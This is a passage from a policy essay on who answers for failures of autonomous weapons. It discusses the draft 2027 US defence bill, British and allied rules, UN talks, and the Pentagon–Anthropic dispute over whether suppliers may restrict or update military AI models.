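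Senator Gallego (2026) sent the defence secretary a letter with six questions about the rewrite and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately trigger accidents to turn those countries against the United States, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. All six questions concern prevention and preparation, and he did not ask who would be held responsible after a failure. About a week after sending the letter, Gallego told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

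Outsiders can do little to check how the existing policy works. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. An October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog found further grounds for concern. Officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

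Responsibility may also move to a new headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and start operating by October 2027. The command could keep a single register of software versions and incidents, but it could also add another office between the people who write a rule and the people who use it.

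### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has considered turning parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework that largely endorses autonomous weapons but requires "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would run a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

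Those two requirements would supply much of what an inquiry needs. To cover the invented case, the records of "logic" would have to include settings elsewhere in the software, such as the one in the boat's radio, and who changed them. The repository would be most useful if it held near misses from before the shooting, because the commander would then have had information that should have warned him.

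Other parts would be harder to apply. The draft requires a fail-safe mechanism that lets people take manual control, which is impossible on a boat with no link. It would also write the directive's senior review into law and give more testing duties to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose proposed budget the Pentagon has cut by two thirds. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgement involves. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, told NOTUS he was not especially worried about its revision but supported a law that would put humans at the centre of decisions to use force.

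The House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). Under research and testing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and another on a repository for tests and evaluation, but no heading in that part mentions human judgement or an incident repository. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's framework in another part of the bill.

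### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's main policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight". A related British policy paper, quoted by The Cove, refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. An inquiry could therefore start with these officers, but the policy is an internal rule and does not decide who is liable for a death.

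The differences between allies matter when they share software. In The Cove's example, an Australian commander approves a strike recommended by a partner's model and asks his legal officer whether they are working to Australia's standard or the partner's. If the strike goes wrong, the people who updated the model may answer to a different government from the commander. NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility", but each country has to investigate its own people.

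A treaty could set a common standard. Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. In September 2025, forty-two states supported meaningful human control in a joint statement. Australia did not join them and has instead co-sponsored papers with Britain and the United States.

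The talks continued in 2026, ahead of the convention's review conference in November. Nothing decided there could bind any state by December, because a new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it and binds only states that accept it. For now, investigators of a mistaken strike must rely on the existing law of armed conflict and on national rules.

### Who may alter a deployed system?

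If the hypothetical engineer had worked for a supplier instead of the navy, the commander might have been even less likely to learn about his change. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, was partly about how much influence a supplier should have over its software once the military depends on it.

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with measures that included designating the company a supply-chain risk. The Arms Control Association calls this response unprecedented and coercive.

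The courts have split over two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, which rest on different laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and in August the court found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

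The government has a serious concern that someone outside the chain of command could weaken or withdraw an AI tool that a commander relies on in the middle of a campaign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude during the war with Iran through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. Supporters of the "any lawful use" policy can add that voters elect the government that decides how to fight, but not its suppliers.

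Anthropic also has a serious argument. A developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and refusing an unsuitable use is one way to meet the duties proposed for developers. Anthropic stated its limits openly, so the government could have bought another product. The California ruling supports the view that officials punished the company for speaking. The September ruling accepts that Anthropic could influence its models, which is different from finding that it had sabotaged one.

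The dispute involves a supplier's power to forbid uses by contract and its power to update the model. Updates are the greater danger to human control because they can change what a model does without the user noticing, whereas officials can read a contract before they sign it. A supplier that strongly objects to an operation has a motive to interfere through an update, but suppliers without such objections may also be able to change their software, and they can do harm by accident.

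A supplier's power over a model depends partly on where the model runs. If the company hosts it, an employee may be able to change it overnight. If the government keeps a frozen copy on its own computers, the company can't alter that copy, but the company's training has already shaped how it responds. A ban on later changes would not remove unwanted behaviour left by that training, so officials would have to test for it.

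NSPM-11 requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. This requirement would have made the invented case easier to investigate, because someone in government would have approved the June change. But it would not have prevented the deaths if that person had known as little about the engagement rule as the engineer did.

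Approval also takes time, and a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off without it, even if the supplier is right. The government therefore needs an official whom suppliers can reach at any hour and who can suspend the system while others examine the problem. Without one, the rule that protects commanders from unwanted changes also exposes them to delays like the one before Dhahran.

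Changing suppliers is a large modification. If the Pentagon replaces Claude in a targeting system with another company's model, the new model may rank the same targets differently even though no commander has changed the instructions. The Cove uses the Anthropic dispute to argue that Australia should decide when an updated, retrained or replaced model needs a new legal review. The case for a new review is strong when a model is replaced, because the existing evidence from tests and missions is about the old model.
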